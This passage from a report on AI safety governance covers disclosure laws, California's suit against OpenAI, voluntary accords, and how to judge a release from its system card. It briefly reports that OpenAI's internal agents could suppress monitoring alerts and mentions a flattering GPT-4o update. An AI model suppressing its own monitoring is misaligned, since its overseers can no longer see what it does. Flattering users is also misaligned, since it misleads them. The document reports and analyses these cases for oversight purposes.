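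The three researchers wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations. Five weeks later it signed an agreement with METR, so the break that Balesni and Korbak had feared did not happen. But OpenAI acknowledged that the agreement's scope was narrower than METR had proposed, and all three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

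### What publication changes

Fable 5's hidden safeguard is the clearest case of disclosure changing a decision. Anthropic made the safeguard visible after a public outcry. People objected to Anthropic's decision to hide it, so testing its accuracy might never have revealed the problem.

Publication also commits a company to a statement it may later have to correct. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report corrected the previous one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report also described how contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and closed the route the same day. Without the August report, readers would have kept relying on a risk assessment that Anthropic no longer thought correct.

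Critics of mandatory disclosure fear that companies will test less candidly if their results can be used against them, as Meta's were. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI also cites the company's report that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. But Attorney General Rob Bonta complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the true extent of its violations, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Publishing less might have strengthened that part of his case. The critics' fear is more justified for companies that can avoid bad results by never running the test. A law can address this by requiring every developer to run certain tests and report the results.

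### What the law requires

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes this approach as making developers reveal their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents. Anthropic supported all three laws.

| Place | Law | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Enacted in 2025 |
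| New York | RAISE Act | In effect from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Passed in early 2026 |

The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls SB 53 the first law in the United States to regulate developers of the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act places duties on these developers, who can meet them by following the voluntary code.

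Disclosure laws make it harder for a company to change its rules quietly, because it can't easily pretend that its published procedure was different. They do less to stop a leader from publishing a bad result and releasing the model anyway. In June, Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough. He proposed compulsory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a release. In November, he suggested that Congress could let a federal centre for AI standards decide when a pause in training is warranted, but neither proposal is law yet.

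Anthropic's lobbying has also drawn criticism. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that a draft bill from Anthropic, leaked in October, would have overridden significant parts of state law, and doubts that passing it would be better than passing nothing. A single national standard would spare companies from following several sets of rules, but a weak one could remove duties that states had already imposed.

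California's suit against OpenAI relies on older, broader law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He alleges that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

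Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. The second remedy matters because a fixed fine can be cheaper than compliance. A company that earns $2 million by launching early and pays a $500,000 fine still gains $1.5 million, but it gains nothing if it has to give up the full $2 million. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law, but the New Mexico ruling has shown that a judge can order a company to change how its chatbots behave.

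The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and provides for independent reviews without clear instructions for carrying them out. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access and protection for evaluators against retaliation. The accord may still have had some effect, since OpenAI said in its November announcement that the new assessments supported its commitments under the accord. But thezvi noticed that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. A company can replace a demanding promise with a vague public agreement and still truthfully say that it kept its word.

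Detailed rules have the opposite weakness, because staff may start asking whether a release complies instead of whether it is safe. Amodei had worried that early legislation would create "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the real dangers. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms thezvi quotes, now makes a related complaint about Amodei's own company, Anthropic. He objects that it wrote a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. OpenAI also keeps a separate document for regulators, but says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices beyond what the law requires.

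A compliance officer with a checklist of OpenAI's tests would have approved the flattering GPT-4o update, because none of those tests measured what worried the expert testers. A legal duty to run tests therefore works best alongside a rule that somebody must answer a tester's written objection, even if the model passes every required test.

### Judging a release from its system card

Most readers will never see a company's internal records, but they can read its system card. Five questions help them tell whether the card explains a decision or only reports scores.

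1. Was the criterion set beforehand? Look for a limit that the company published before it had the results, in the card or in its safety framework. "Better than the last model" is a comparison, and it may hide a poor result.

2. Was the tested version the one released? Compare the model, instructions, classifiers and settings. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Results from an early checkpoint alone may be out of date, because later training can change behaviour.

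3. Which findings stayed open? Look for failures that the company describes without claiming to have fixed them, and for fixes that protect only one of its products.

4. Who could say no? Look for a named person or body, what they advised, and whether anyone overruled them. An outside evaluator's report may help if the evaluator was free to publish it.

5. What changed because of the tests? A delay, a restriction or a repair is evidence that somebody acted on the results. A card with many tests and no consequences may describe an excellent model or a company that ignored what it found.

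Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 answers some of these questions well. As for the criterion, Anthropic's safety policy had been in force since February, but it concerns large-scale dangers. A reader can't tell from the 90% score for conversations about suicide and self-harm whether 80% would have stopped the release, or whether anyone had set a limit.

The card is more helpful about versions, because it gives results for the model with and without claude.ai's instructions. But the tests of harmful and harmless requests left out the extra classifiers in Anthropic's products, so neither set of results from those tests describes exactly what a claude.ai user gets.

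The card's strongest part is its account of unresolved problems. It records that Anthropic addressed the over-detailed replies about grooming only by changing claude.ai's instructions, and that fiction and role play remain weak points. Readers can tell from this where to be careful, but not when Anthropic expects to fix the model itself.

The change to the instructions also partly answers the fifth question, since a test led to a repair. It doesn't show whether any result delayed the launch or nearly prevented it. The scores don't show who could have refused the release, and METR's team didn't move into Anthropic until October. To judge the launch decision, a reader would need to know the limit for self-harm conversations, when Anthropic set it, and what advice was given to whoever approved the launch.
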